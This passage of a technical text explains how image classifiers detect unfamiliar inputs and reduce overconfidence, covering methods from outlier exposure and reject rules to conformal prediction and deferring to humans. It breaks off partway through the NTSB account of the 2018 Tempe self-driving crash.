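A score that is good at detecting unfamiliar inputs can be useless for detecting wrong answers, and vice versa. Krumpl and colleagues compared three scores across their 56 networks: softmax confidence, distance to the nearest training examples, and GRAM, which uses statistics from many layers of the network. The table gives the average AUROC for separating each pair of groups.

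| Score | Correct from misclassified | Correct from unfamiliar | Misclassified from unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.68 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.63 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| GRAM | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

GRAM is good at detecting unfamiliar images, but its score contains no information about whether the model has labeled a familiar image correctly. Softmax confidence is much better at finding these errors, but it often fails to separate misclassified images from unfamiliar ones. This is a weakness when the aim is to find new kinds of object, but not when it is to avoid wrong labels, because the detector should then flag both groups.

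A model's errors on familiar inputs can greatly outnumber the unfamiliar inputs it receives. The network behind the 64.4% figure classifies 90.1% of ImageNet's validation images correctly. At that accuracy, in the example with 100,000 photographs, it would mislabel about 9,890 of the familiar ones, as well as all 100 unfamiliar ones. A perfect detector of unfamiliar photographs would remove only 1% of the wrong labels.

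Models do not always give worse answers on unfamiliar inputs. In 111 of Yu and colleagues' 264 settings, the networks predicted the properties of unfamiliar materials at least as accurately as those of familiar ones. A detector that correctly flagged those materials as unfamiliar would have given a misleading warning about the predictions. In the other settings, errors were larger on unfamiliar materials, and the best detector's AUROC tended to rise with the size of the gap, by about 0.18 for each doubling of the error.

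Yu and colleagues also measured how well the detectors picked out bad predictions. They withheld predictions for the materials each detector scored as most unusual, then measured the error in the remaining predictions. On a scale where withholding predictions at random scores 0 and withholding the largest errors first scores 1, the detectors' average scores ranged from 0.14 to 0.37.

When people will act on a classifier's labels, detecting wrong answers seems more useful than detecting unfamiliar inputs. A test would then count any label for the shoe as an error, but a rotated 7 only if the classifier mislabelled it. Similarly, Li and colleagues point out that when medical images come from a new hospital, it is often more useful for a model to classify them correctly than to flag them as different.

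A novelty score is still useful in such a system, because confidence alone will miss errors like those on the striped textures. Sometimes the user is also looking for novel inputs. A biologist searching camera-trap photographs for species missing from the classifier's list would have little use for an alarm about a blurred picture of a common deer.

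## Training models to be less confident away from their data

Developers can add a detector, which leaves the classifier unchanged, or they can change the classifier itself so that it is less confident on unfamiliar inputs. Most methods that change the classifier aim to make it assign equal probability to every class on such inputs.

*A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (Liu, Padhy and colleagues, 2022) gives a reason to aim for equal probabilities on unfamiliar inputs. Suppose a classifier has no information about which of ten classes is right. The Brier score, where lower is better, adds up the squared differences between its probabilities and the truth, which is 1 for the right class and 0 for the others. Equal probabilities score 0.9² + 9 × 0.1² = 0.90 whichever class is right, while a 99.9% confident answer scores almost 0 if it is right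 and almost 2 if it is wrong. The paper proves that equal probabilities give the best worst-case score, under the Brier score and a broad family of other scoring rules. But planning for the worst case isn't always appropriate. If a vehicle classifier receives its first pickup truck, leaning towards "truck" makes more sense than equal probabilities.

### Outlier exposure

The most direct remedy is to include unfamiliar images in training and penalise confidence on them. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, add a second term to the usual loss. For a classifier with K classes and probabilities p₁ to p_K, the loss is

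average of −log(probability of the correct class) on familiar images + λ × average of −(log p₁ + … + log p_K)/K on outliers

With ten classes, the second average has a minimum of 2.30, reached when all the probabilities are equal. An output like the one for Dupont's chicken, with 99.9% on one digit and the rest spread evenly, has a loss of 8.19. The number λ sets how much the outliers count, and Hendrycks and colleagues used 0.5 for images.

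Researchers fine-tuned a CIFAR-10 network with pictures from a huge web collection, excluding any that also appear in CIFAR. They then used softmax confidence to detect eight other kinds of unfamiliar image. The average AUROC rose from 0.893 to 0.978, and the error rate on familiar images barely changed, from 5.16% to 5.27%. A network trained with outliers from the start had a lower error rate of 4.26%.

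The benefit can extend to images quite unlike the outliers used in training. When a house-number classifier was trained with natural photographs as outliers, its AUROC for detecting emojis and other icons rose from 0.964 to 0.998. Variety in the outliers seems to matter more than their number. Fifty thousand web pictures worked almost as well as the full collection, but a CIFAR-100 network hardly improved when its outliers came from the ten classes of CIFAR-10.

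### Noise and a worst-case search

Hein and colleagues used noise instead of photographs, so they didn't need to collect any outliers. They made half of their noise images by shuffling the pixels of training images and half from random pixels, then blurred them and restored the contrast. Their loss also has two parts:

average of −log(probability of the correct class) on familiar images + λ × average of log(largest probability) on noise

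The second part is again lowest at equal probabilities. With λ = 1, half of every training batch is noise.

A network can learn to be uncertain on these noise images and still be confident on slightly different ones. Hein and colleagues therefore developed a second version that adds a worst-case search. Starting from each noise image, the search takes 40 small steps in directions that raise the network's confidence, changing no pixel by more than 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Training then penalises confidence on the resulting image.

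The table gives the average confidence of their CIFAR-10 networks, with the test error in the last row.

| Test images | Ordinary training | With noise | With noise and search |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| Noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 100% | 98.5% | 11.2% |
| House numbers | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |
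| *Test error on CIFAR-10* | 8.87% | 8.87% | 8.44% |

The search fixed the overconfidence on altered noise, and both versions reduced it on house numbers. Neither helped with CIFAR-100, whose photographs resemble the training images but show other classes. The digit networks also improved less on inputs that resembled their training data. With the search, their average confidence fell from 65% to 24% on clothing, but only from 82% to 75% on handwritten letters. Their test error rose slightly, from 0.51% to 0.66%.

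These are still ReLU networks, so the confidence theorem applies to them. In the brightening test described earlier, the CIFAR-10 network trained with the search still reached 99.9% confidence on random noise, though the median brightening factor needed rose from 8 to 45. For CIFAR-100, the median factor was 9.9 with either kind of training.

### Outliers that nobody collected

Both methods lower an average over the outliers in the training set. They extend the region where the training data constrain the network, but beyond that region something other than the training data still determines its output.

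The network may also learn a shortcut, reducing the outlier loss by responding to a feature that the collected outliers share but later ones may lack. When Hendrycks and colleagues made outliers by adding noise to images, the classifier soon memorised the noise pattern and was no better at detecting other kinds of outliers.

The gains are smallest where unfamiliar images closely resemble familiar ones. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a classifier on 365 kinds of scene, with a wide range of ImageNet photographs as outliers. Its AUROC on 69 further kinds of scene rose only from 0.615 to 0.631. *Exposing Outlier Exposure* (2022) adds that outliers fall short when the familiar data are very diverse or the anomalies are subtle. On a dataset of manufactured products, random natural images were not very informative, probably because a photograph of a beach shows little about what a faulty part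 looks like. Li and colleagues found that outliers can also reduce accuracy on shifted images of familiar classes.

### An extra class that grows faster than the others

A "none of the above" class needs outliers as training examples too. In an ordinary network, its logit is another weighted sum of the features, so the class occupies a region of the input space like any other. Far along a ray, every logit changes linearly, and the one with the greatest slope ends up largest. Training on outliers does not guarantee that this will be the "none" logit.

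Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, change the formula for the extra class. They square every feature and allow only positive weights:

extra logit = w₁f₁² + w₂f₂² + … + b

The extra class's logit grows with the squares of the features, while the ordinary logits grow at most in proportion to the features. The paper proves that, as a result, no original class can approach 100% confidence as an input grows without limit. For ReLU networks, it also proves that the extra class eventually has the largest probability in almost every direction.

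In the earlier two-feature digit example, enlarging an unfamiliar image's features from (0.2, 1.99) to (2, 19.9) raised its logit for "8" from 0.6 to 6. Suppose the extra class has a weight of 0.1 on each squared feature and a bias of −3. Its logit for the enlarged image is 0.1 × (2² + 19.9²) − 3 = 37, far above 6, so the program returns "none".

The extra logit is −2.6 for both the familiar 8, with features (2, 0), and the original unfamiliar image. The guarantee therefore doesn't help at ordinary sizes, where the result depends entirely on the learned weights. If outliers in training raise the second weight to 2, the extra class gets 93% on the unfamiliar image and still almost nothing on the 8.

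Rashid and colleagues trained their networks with 300,000 random images as outliers. The table gives FPR@95 for CIFAR-10 networks. Two columns use noise moved far from the data, either multiplied by 10,000 or shifted 10,000 units in a random direction. The last column averages results over six ordinary test sets.

| Method | Multiplied noise | Shifted noise | Ordinary tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 100% | 99.7% | 51.1% |
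| Outlier exposure | 100% | 100% | 11.7% |
| Plain "none" class | 20% | 40% | 5.7% |
| Squared-feature class | 0% | 0% | 6.0% |
| Gaussian mixture on features | 0% | 0% | 38.0% |

The figures for the plain "none" class are averages over five training runs, with error bars of 20 and 24.5 points. These exactly match the standard errors expected if one run accepted all the multiplied noise, two runs accepted all the shifted noise, and the other runs accepted none. Whether a plain "none" class works far from the data therefore seems to depend on the random start.

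On ordinary images, the benefit came from training on outliers, and squaring the features made almost no difference. Squaring did add protection for inputs that no camera could produce. For most transformers, that protection matters less than the results on ordinary images, because layer normalisation already bounds their logits. Hendrycks and colleagues found a reject class less effective than softmax confidence with outlier exposure, which is the opposite of the order in this table, so the ranking probably depends on the network and the outliers.

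### Several networks, or uncertain weights

Earlier sections measured uncertainty by how much several networks disagree. Averaging the networks' probabilities is also a remedy for overconfidence away from the training data. Researchers call such a set of networks a deep ensemble. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) proposed ensembles partly to get high uncertainty on inputs from a dataset other than the training one.

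Averaging helps only if the networks disagree. Far along a ray, each ReLU network assigns almost all of its probability to one class. If six of ten networks predict "8" and four predict "2", the ensemble's confidence in "8" approaches 60%, but if all ten predict "8", it approaches 100%. Liu, Padhy and colleagues also point out that an ensemble can inherit its members' overconfidence.

A Bayesian network replaces each single weight with a probability distribution and averages the predictions over it. Doing this for millions of weights is expensive. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, showed that for two classes it is enough to treat only the last layer this way. They use a Laplace approximation, which puts a bell curve around the trained weights. The curve is wide in directions where the weights could change without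 much harm to the fit. If m is the trained lead of one class over the other and v is the variance of that lead, the confidence is approximately

1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = |m| / √(1 + πv/8)

As an input moves out along a ray, m eventually grows in proportion to the distance and v in proportion to the distance squared. The square root then grows as fast as m, so z levels off and the confidence stays below a limit under 100%. The predicted class does not change, because z is zero exactly where m is.

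In the earlier example with one input x, where class A leads by 2x − 1, suppose the slope of 2 has a standard deviation of 2. The confidence at x = 10 then falls from almost 100% to 82%, and it never exceeds 83% however large x becomes. At x = 1, where the model has data, it drops from 73% to 65%.

The limit may still be close to 100% if the data determine the weights closely, which makes the bell curve narrow. The theorem also covers only two classes, and results with more were mixed. On noise multiplied by 2,000, confidence fell from 98.7% to 17.4% for Kristiadi and colleagues' ten-class CIFAR-10 network, but only from 100% to 99.9% for their digit network. On ordinary images of house numbers, the CIFAR-10 network's confidence fell from 62.5% to 45.9%. The AUROC rose only from 0.958 to 0.964, partly because confidence on familiar images fell too.

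### Ensembles and last layers under increasing shift

Ovadia and colleagues compared ensembles of ten networks with several methods that need less computation, including a Bayesian last layer. They fitted that layer by variational inference, which adjusts the bell curve during training, so their results do not directly test Kristiadi and colleagues' version. They distorted photographs in 16 ways at five strengths, producing 80 test sets. The table gives the median and 75th percentile of the calibration error (ECE) across these sets.

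| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, three-quarters | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, three-quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Bayesian last layer | 0.135 | 0.275 | 0.106 | 0.148 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Every method's calibration worsened as the shift increased, but the ensemble's worsened most slowly. A single network with twice as many filters showed no such improvement, so the ensemble's advantage did not come simply from its size. Five networks gave most of the benefit of ten. The Bayesian last layer was about as badly calibrated as the single network.

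Ensembles did not always do better than single networks. On data about clicks on advertisements, where Ovadia and colleagues replaced categories at random, the ensemble's median expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.100, slightly worse than the single network's 0.097. Another test mixed DNA sequences from ten groups of bacteria that the models had been trained on with sequences from 60 groups that they had not. The ensemble did best, but fewer than 65% of the predictions it made with at least 90% confidence were right.

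In a later test, the 2026 last-layer ensemble described earlier still detected near-OOD images less well than a score based on feature distances.

### Networks that preserve distance

A Gaussian process's predictions return to a default far from its data, as in the house-price example. If the default for every logit is zero, all classes get equal probability on distant inputs. The variance also rises to a maximum there, which lowers confidence further through the same kind of formula as in the Bayesian last layer. However, a Gaussian process with a standard kernel tends to predict poorly when applied directly to images.

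SNGP, the spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process that Liu, Padhy and colleagues describe, uses a network to compute features and a Gaussian process in place of the last layer. The Gaussian process can respond only to distances between features. If the network gives a shoe the same features as an 8, the distance is zero and the confidence stays high. SNGP therefore also limits how much the network can stretch or squash distances. For any two inputs x and x′ with features h(x) and h(x′), the aim is

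L₁ × distance(x, x′) ≤ distance(h(x), h(x′)) ≤ L₂ × distance(x, x′)

The lower limit keeps different inputs from being mapped to the same features, and the upper limit keeps tiny changes to an input, such as pixel noise, from changing the features much.

Many modern networks consist of residual blocks, which add a correction g(x) to their input x. Suppose the corrections for two inputs never differ by more than a fraction α of the distance between the inputs. Each block then multiplies that distance by a factor between 1 − α and 1 + α. With α = 0.1, ten blocks keep the distance between 0.35 and 2.6 times its original value. With α = 0.5, the limits are 0.001 and 58, so different inputs can end up almost identical.

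Spectral normalisation enforces the upper limit during training. It estimates the most that each weight matrix can stretch any vector, and scales the matrix down if that figure is too high. A very strict limit would let each block change its input very little, so developers choose a looser one that preserves accuracy. Most networks also compress a large image into far fewer features, so they cannot preserve distances exactly.

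On a toy problem with two crescent-shaped classes, neither change worked alone. With only the distance limits, the network was still confident far from the data, and with only the Gaussian process, unfamiliar points collapsed onto familiar features. Kristiadi and colleagues' results for larger networks with a Gaussian-process output but no distance limits are consistent with this. When the network was trained on CIFAR-10, its confidence on multiplied noise was 56.5%, much lower than the ordinary network's 98.7% but far above 10%. Its confidence on photographs of scenes was 77.9%, slightly higher than the ordinary network's 74.5%. Collapsed features may not be the only cause of this remaining confidence, since Liu, Padhy and colleagues found that a similar approximation to a Gaussian process does not always return to its default.

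SNGP uses a different approximation, which in a simple test returned to the default apart from some ripples. Liu, Padhy and colleagues introduced the method in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020). They report that it consistently outperformed other single-network methods at calibration and at detecting unfamiliar inputs, on both image and language tasks, and added little to prediction time.

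Distance still has to correspond to a meaningful difference. A handwritten "B" may share more pixels with some 8s than those 8s share with each other, so preserving pixel distances does not make the "B" look unfamiliar. The Gaussian mixture in Rashid and colleagues' table comes from a design by Mukhoti and colleagues that also measures how far features lie from the training data. Rashid and colleagues fitted it to an ordinary network, where it showed a related weakness. It rejected all the distant noise but accepted 38% of the ordinary unfamiliar images.

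### Guarantees, costs and data

| Remedy | Guarantee far from the data | Main cost | Extra data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | None | Some extra training | Varied outliers |
| Noise with worst-case search | None | 40 search steps per noise image | Generated noise |
| Plain "none" class | None | One extra output | Varied outliers |
| Squared-feature class | Extra class becomes most probable, for almost every direction in a ReLU network | One extra output | Varied outliers |
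| Deep ensemble | None | Training and running every member | None |
| Bayesian last layer | With two classes, confidence stays below a limit under 100% | A short fitting step, no retraining | Noise, to set the spread of the weights |
| SNGP | Nearly equal probabilities, if features preserve distance | Training with both changes | None |

A Bayesian last layer takes so little computation that a developer could add one to almost any trained classifier. On CIFAR-10, Kristiadi and colleagues needed 23 seconds to fit it, and predictions for the whole test set took 1.7 seconds instead of 1.2. A more detailed approximation that covered every layer took 151 seconds to predict the same test set.

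Developers can also combine remedies that fail on different inputs. Kristiadi and colleagues added Laplace approximations to networks trained with outlier exposure or with Hein and colleagues' noise. The combination detected ordinary unfamiliar images well and stayed uncertain far from the data. Liu, Padhy and colleagues recommend ensembles of SNGP networks when enough computing power is available, because disagreement among the members adds uncertainty near the boundaries between classes, and each member becomes less confident as inputs get farther from the data.

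## Declining to answer and what happens next

A classifier returns its most probable label, however low its confidence, unless a reject rule replaces that label with "no answer". With this rule, the system is in effect a partial function again, because it assigns a digit to some images and none to others.

A reject rule is less exact than the rule against dividing by zero. It rejects some digits that the classifier would have labelled correctly and accepts some images of shoes. A rejected image may also still need a label, which someone else then has to provide.

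### Chow's rule

If we know what errors and rejections cost, a short calculation gives the best threshold. Let a wrong answer cost 1, a right answer 0 and a rejection c. If the most probable class has probability p, answering costs 1 − p on average. This is no more than the cost of rejecting when 1 − p ≤ c, so the rule is

answer only if p ≥ 1 − c

This is Chow's rule, named after C. K. Chow, who wrote *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). At exactly 1 − c the two costs are equal, and some versions reject there instead. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2020) assumes that c is below 0.5, so the model always rejects when its chance of being right is below one half.

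With c = 0.1, the threshold is 0.9. If an image has a top probability of 0.95, the expected penalty for answering is 0.05, which is lower than the 0.1 penalty for rejecting it. If the top probability is 0.7, the expected penalty for answering is 0.3, so the rule rejects the image. The 80% threshold in Kang and colleagues' reward scheme comes from the same arithmetic, with c = 0.2.

The derivation treats p as the true probability that the answer is right. Suppose a network gives a shoe a 0.99 probability of being an "8". Chow's rule then calculates an average cost of 0.01 for answering and returns "8". The actual cost is 1, because the answer is wrong, and that is ten times the cost of a rejection. To reject this shoe, c would have to be below 0.01, and the rule would then also reject every digit with a confidence of 0.98. It would still accept most of the clothing images in Dupont's test,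 because their confidences were above 0.99.

*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule doesn't give the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. This could help if a network often mistakes shoes for 8s and rarely for 2s, but a stricter threshold for "8" would also reject more real 8s. Chow's rule depends only on whether p is above the threshold, so Charoenphakdee and colleagues train a yes/no classifier for each class to decide that directly, without estimating exact probabilities. Those classifiers still learn from familiar data, so nothing constrains their decisions on a shoe.

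### The best rule when unfamiliar inputs are mixed in

Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, derived the rule that should replace Chow's when some inputs are unfamiliar. Let a be the penalty for rejecting a familiar input and b the penalty for accepting an unfamiliar one, with 1 − a − b left as the penalty for mislabelling a familiar one. The best rule rejects an input if

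(1 − a − b) × (1 − p) + b × r > a

Here r is the input's probability density among unfamiliar inputs divided by its density among familiar ones. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, a clear digit with p = 0.99 and r = 0.01 scores 0.007 + 0.002 = 0.009, so the program answers. A shoe with the same p but r = 50 scores 10.007, so the program rejects it. The best rule always rejects inputs where the training distribution has zero density. If b is zero, the formula reduces to Chow's rule.

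Narasimhan and colleagues also proved that a plain confidence threshold can be arbitrarily bad, even for a classifier that has learned its own classes perfectly. For example, a smudged character might have a 90% chance of being a "B" and a 10% chance of being an "8". A classifier that knows only digits must divide 100% among them, so it gives "8" a probability of 100%. The more completely the shape of a character from an unknown class rules out the other digits, the more confident the classifier is in the one that remains.

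The rule is hard to apply because r depends on unfamiliar inputs that the developer has not seen. Narasimhan and colleagues approximate it by combining a confidence score with an OOD detector's score, so their method inherits the detector's errors. According to *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data* (2022), improving the detection of unfamiliar inputs often worsens performance on the combined task. Rejecting a familiar image does no extra harm if the classifier would have mislabelled it anyway, but a detector's benchmark score counts that rejection as a mistake.

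### Selective prediction

The cost of declining, c, is often hard to quantify. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) gives the example of disengaging an autopilot. Instead of setting c, a designer can choose an acceptable error rate and have the system answer as many inputs as possible without exceeding it. Coverage is the share of inputs that the system answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers.

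Suppose a classifier labels ten digits with confidences of 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.95, 0.92, 0.90, 0.81, 0.70, 0.62 and 0.45, and that the labels at 0.92, 0.70 and 0.45 are wrong.

| Threshold | Answered | Wrong | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 3 | 100% | 30% |
| 0.60 | 9 | 2 | 90% | 22% |
| 0.75 | 7 | 1 | 70% | 14% |
| 0.91 | 5 | 1 | 50% | 20% |
| 0.94 | 4 | 0 | 40% | 0% |

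Plotting the last two columns against each other gives the risk-coverage curve. A stricter threshold does not always help. Here, raising the threshold from 0.75 to 0.91 increases the error rate because it discards two correct answers and keeps the high-confidence mistake. If the three wrong labels had received the lowest confidences, the system could have answered seven digits without an error.

Four correct answers out of four are weak evidence of a low error rate. A model with a true error rate of 53% would still get all four right about 5% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%, a developer who fixed the threshold for answering in advance would need about 300 answered examples with no mistakes.

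Geifman and El-Yaniv turned this reasoning into a procedure. It sorts held-out examples by confidence and searches for a threshold. At each candidate, it calculates the highest error rate that is still plausible given the mistakes among the accepted examples. Trying several thresholds gives more chances of a lucky result, so the procedure divides the permitted chance of failure among them. The guarantee is

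probability that the selective risk exceeds the target < δ

where the probability is over the random draw of held-out examples. It holds for any confidence score, although a poor score may leave very low coverage or a bound that misses the target.

"Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks" describes a system that declines to answer on some inputs to keep the error rate on the rest below a chosen target. The paper tests it on a CIFAR-10 network with an error rate of about 6.5%, allowing a 0.1% chance that the true error rate exceeds the target. With a target of 1%, the system answered 78.6% of the test images and got 0.92% of those wrong. With a target of 5%, it answered 96.0% and got 4.86% wrong. On ImageNet, it guaranteed an error rate of 2% while answering almost 60% of the images, counting an answer as right if the correct label was among the network's top five.

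### Zero errors, at a price

A system that can decline to answer can sometimes avoid errors altogether. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, assume that the labels contain no noise and that the true rule is one of a known set of candidates. Their strategy keeps every candidate that fits the training data and answers only where all of them agree. Since the true rule is among them, every answer is right.

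For example, suppose a model must label homes "small" or "large", and the true rule is a cut-off at some whole number of square metres. If a 110 m² home in the training data is small and a 140 m² one is large, the cut-off lies between them. The strategy rejects sizes in that gap and answers everywhere else. It correctly labels a 2,000 m² palace "large", even though no training example was close to that size. So if the true rule is a cut-off, as assumed, the strategy also avoids errors on unfamiliar inputs. But it labels a home of −5 m² "small", because under the assumed rule every input has a correct label.

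El-Yaniv and Wiener proved that if a system must never err and has a finite number of candidate rules, the share of inputs it rejects shrinks at least as fast as 1/m, where m is the number of training examples. This guarantee applies only to new inputs from the training distribution. No such guarantee is possible in general with infinitely many candidate rules. Even if the rules simply divide the data with a straight line or plane, some distributions force the system to reject every input.

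The error rate in Geifman and El-Yaniv's guarantee also depends on the input distribution. Adding a shoe image with a confidence of 0.99 to the ten digit images raises the selective risk of the rule with a threshold of 0.94 from 0% to 20%, because the rule now answers five images and gets the shoe wrong.

*Certify or Refuse* (2026) extends such guarantees to covariate shift by assuming a fixed limit on how many times more common any input can become than it was in training. This assumption allows for more rotated 7s if the training distribution included some, but it excludes inputs absent from training, such as shoes. The paper also assigns infinite risk to a rule that never answers, so nobody can meet the target by sending every case to a person. For arbitrary shifts, *Learning When to Stop* (2026) concludes that a guarantee needs either further assumptions about the data or a system that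 does not commit to an answer on every input.

### Conformal prediction

A model can also hedge by returning several labels. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed in the 1990s, turns any classifier's outputs into a set of labels that contains the right one with a chosen probability, 1 − α. It uses n held-out examples, called calibration examples:

1. Give each calibration example a score that is high when the model did badly on it, such as 1 minus the probability of the correct label.
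2. Sort the scores and take the one at position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. This is the quantile.
3. For a new input, calculate the same score for every possible label and return all the labels whose score is no higher than the quantile.

Suppose nine calibration digits have scores of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.08, 0.15, 0.30, 0.60 and 0.90, and α is 0.2. The quantile is the score at position 0.8 × 10 = 8, which is 0.60, so the program returns every label with a probability of at least 1 − 0.60 = 0.40. A clear 8 with a probability of 0.97 gives the set {8}. An ambiguous mark with probabilities of 0.48 for "1" and 0.45 for "7" gives {1, 7}. If no label reaches 0.40, the set is empty, which amounts to a refusal.

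The guarantee follows from counting. If a new digit comes from the same source as the other nine, the score of its correct label is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking. It has an 80% chance of being among the lowest eight, in which case the set contains the correct label. This holds even if the model is inaccurate, although a poor model produces larger sets.

The 80% is an average over all inputs. If a tenth of the digits are badly written, the sets could contain the right label for 84% of the clear ones and only 44% of the bad ones, and the average would still be 80%.

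The counting argument holds only if the examples are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change their joint probability. Nine digits followed by a shoe are not exchangeable. The shoe that got 93.6% for "8" in the first softmax example has a score of 0.064 for that label. The program therefore returns {8}, as it does for a clear digit, even though no set of digits could contain the right label for a shoe.

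### Reweighting the calibration examples

In *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019) correct for covariate shift by weighting each calibration example by its probability density in the new setting divided by its density in training. If faint digits become three times as common, each faint calibration digit counts three times as much when the program finds the quantile. The new input also gets a weight, attached to an infinitely high score, in case its own score is higher than all the others.

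Tibshirani and colleagues tested reweighting on 1,503 measurements of the noise from aircraft wing sections. The output was an interval meant to contain the true value 90% of the time. Without a shift between the training and test data, the intervals did so 90.2% of the time, on average over 5,000 random splits of the data. When the researchers resampled the test data to favour certain measurements, this fell to 82.2%. Reweighting with the true ratio of the test density to the training density raised it to 90.8%.

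Reweighting reduces the effective size of the calibration set, which is commonly estimated as (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights). If eight of nine examples have a weight of 1 and the ninth has a weight of 8, the set is equivalent to only about 3.6 equally weighted examples. In the wing experiment, coverage varied more from one split to the next after reweighting.

When the new input has a large enough weight, the method returns every possible label. For example, with nine calibration digits of weight 1 and α = 0.2, a new image with a weight above 2.25 makes the quantile infinite, so the set contains all ten digits. This is reasonable for an image that was rare in training, and it still satisfies the guarantee, but it doesn't help anyone decide what to do. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) makes the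 same point about intervals too wide to inform a decision, and argues that such systems need a way to abstain.

The repair requires that the relation between inputs and labels stay the same and that the training distribution give some probability to every kind of input the new setting can produce. Shoes violate both conditions. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) stresses that the developer must also know the density ratio or approximate it well, which is difficult for inputs with many dimensions.

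### Handing the case to a person

After a model declines to answer under any of these rules, someone usually still has to decide the case. A patient still needs treatment after a diagnostic model abstains, for example. The case usually goes to a person, whose mistakes then become part of c in Chow's rule. If a doctor gets 38% of the declined cases wrong, c is at least 0.38, and the model should answer whenever its chance of being right is above 62%.

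Researchers usually estimate the benefit of deferral by combining a model's past answers with answers that people gave on their own. This assumes that people decide the same way after a model declines as they would without a model. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this assumption with 259 clinicians in nine US states. Each clinician read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and decided on treatments for three possible causes: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease.

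The clinicians judged three cases alone and then six with a model's predictions. For one randomly chosen group, the software withheld the wrong predictions and displayed "the model defers to you". It also withheld some correct predictions, about 11% of all those withheld, to imitate an imperfect reject rule. The table covers only the decisions for which the rule would withhold a prediction.

| Setting | Correct decisions | Unneeded treatments given | Needed treatments missed |
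|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| All predictions shown | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| Predictions withheld | 55% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the predictions recovered part of the lost accuracy, and the remaining gap from 62% was not statistically significant. Unneeded treatments returned to their original level, but clinicians still missed needed treatments as often as when they saw wrong predictions. After the three cases they judged alone, the clinicians in this group had to tick a box confirming that a deferral was not a judgment about the patient. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some still took a deferral as a sign that the condition was absent, or that the conditions still displayed came to mind more easily.

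Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool and by 2 points among those who had. The study was too small to test that difference properly, and the experienced group also included more physicians. The clinicians were answering an online survey and might behave differently on a ward. The researchers used the known diagnoses to decide what to withhold, so their reject rule was better than any real one.

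An earlier conservation experiment, *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021), had a more encouraging result. Jabbour and colleagues report that deferral reduced the harm from wrong predictions in that experiment, where people saw either all of the model's output or none of it. Hiding only part of the output may therefore mislead people in a way that hiding all of it does not.

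### Learning when to defer

Whether to hand a case to a person should depend on the person's accuracy as well as the model's confidence, because the person may find the case just as hard. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of labelling a blurred photograph correctly. If a wrong label counts as a loss of 1, the model's expected loss is 0.30. Asking an expert adds a loss of 0.05, so deferring to one who is right 95% of the time has an expected loss of 0.10, and the system should defer. If the expert is right only 60% of the time, the expected loss from deferring rises to 0.45 and the model should answer.

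Methods for learning to defer estimate these chances from examples that experts have also labelled. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) tests a method with three simulated experts, built from people's real labels for CIFAR-10 photographs and each knowledgeable about only four of the ten classes. The method learned to send photographs to suitable experts. The experts it chose were substantially more accurate than those chosen by a baseline that deferred to a randomly chosen expert whenever the classifier's confidence was below 0.5.

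Methods that learn when to defer to experts also make assumptions about the distribution of cases. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) states that its analysis applies to a fixed distribution and does not cover experts whose behaviour changes or who are unavailable. Other recent papers address those problems, including *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) and, for congested experts, *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026). The estimate of who is more likely to be right is also learned, so on an unfamiliar input it has as little data behind it as the classifier does.

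### The crash in Tempe

A clinician can take a few minutes over a case the model declines, but a car at 44 miles per hour covers about 20 metres every second. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a modified Volvo driven by Uber's experimental software struck and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

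The software combined data from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser light. It labelled each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", and then predicted where the object would go.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
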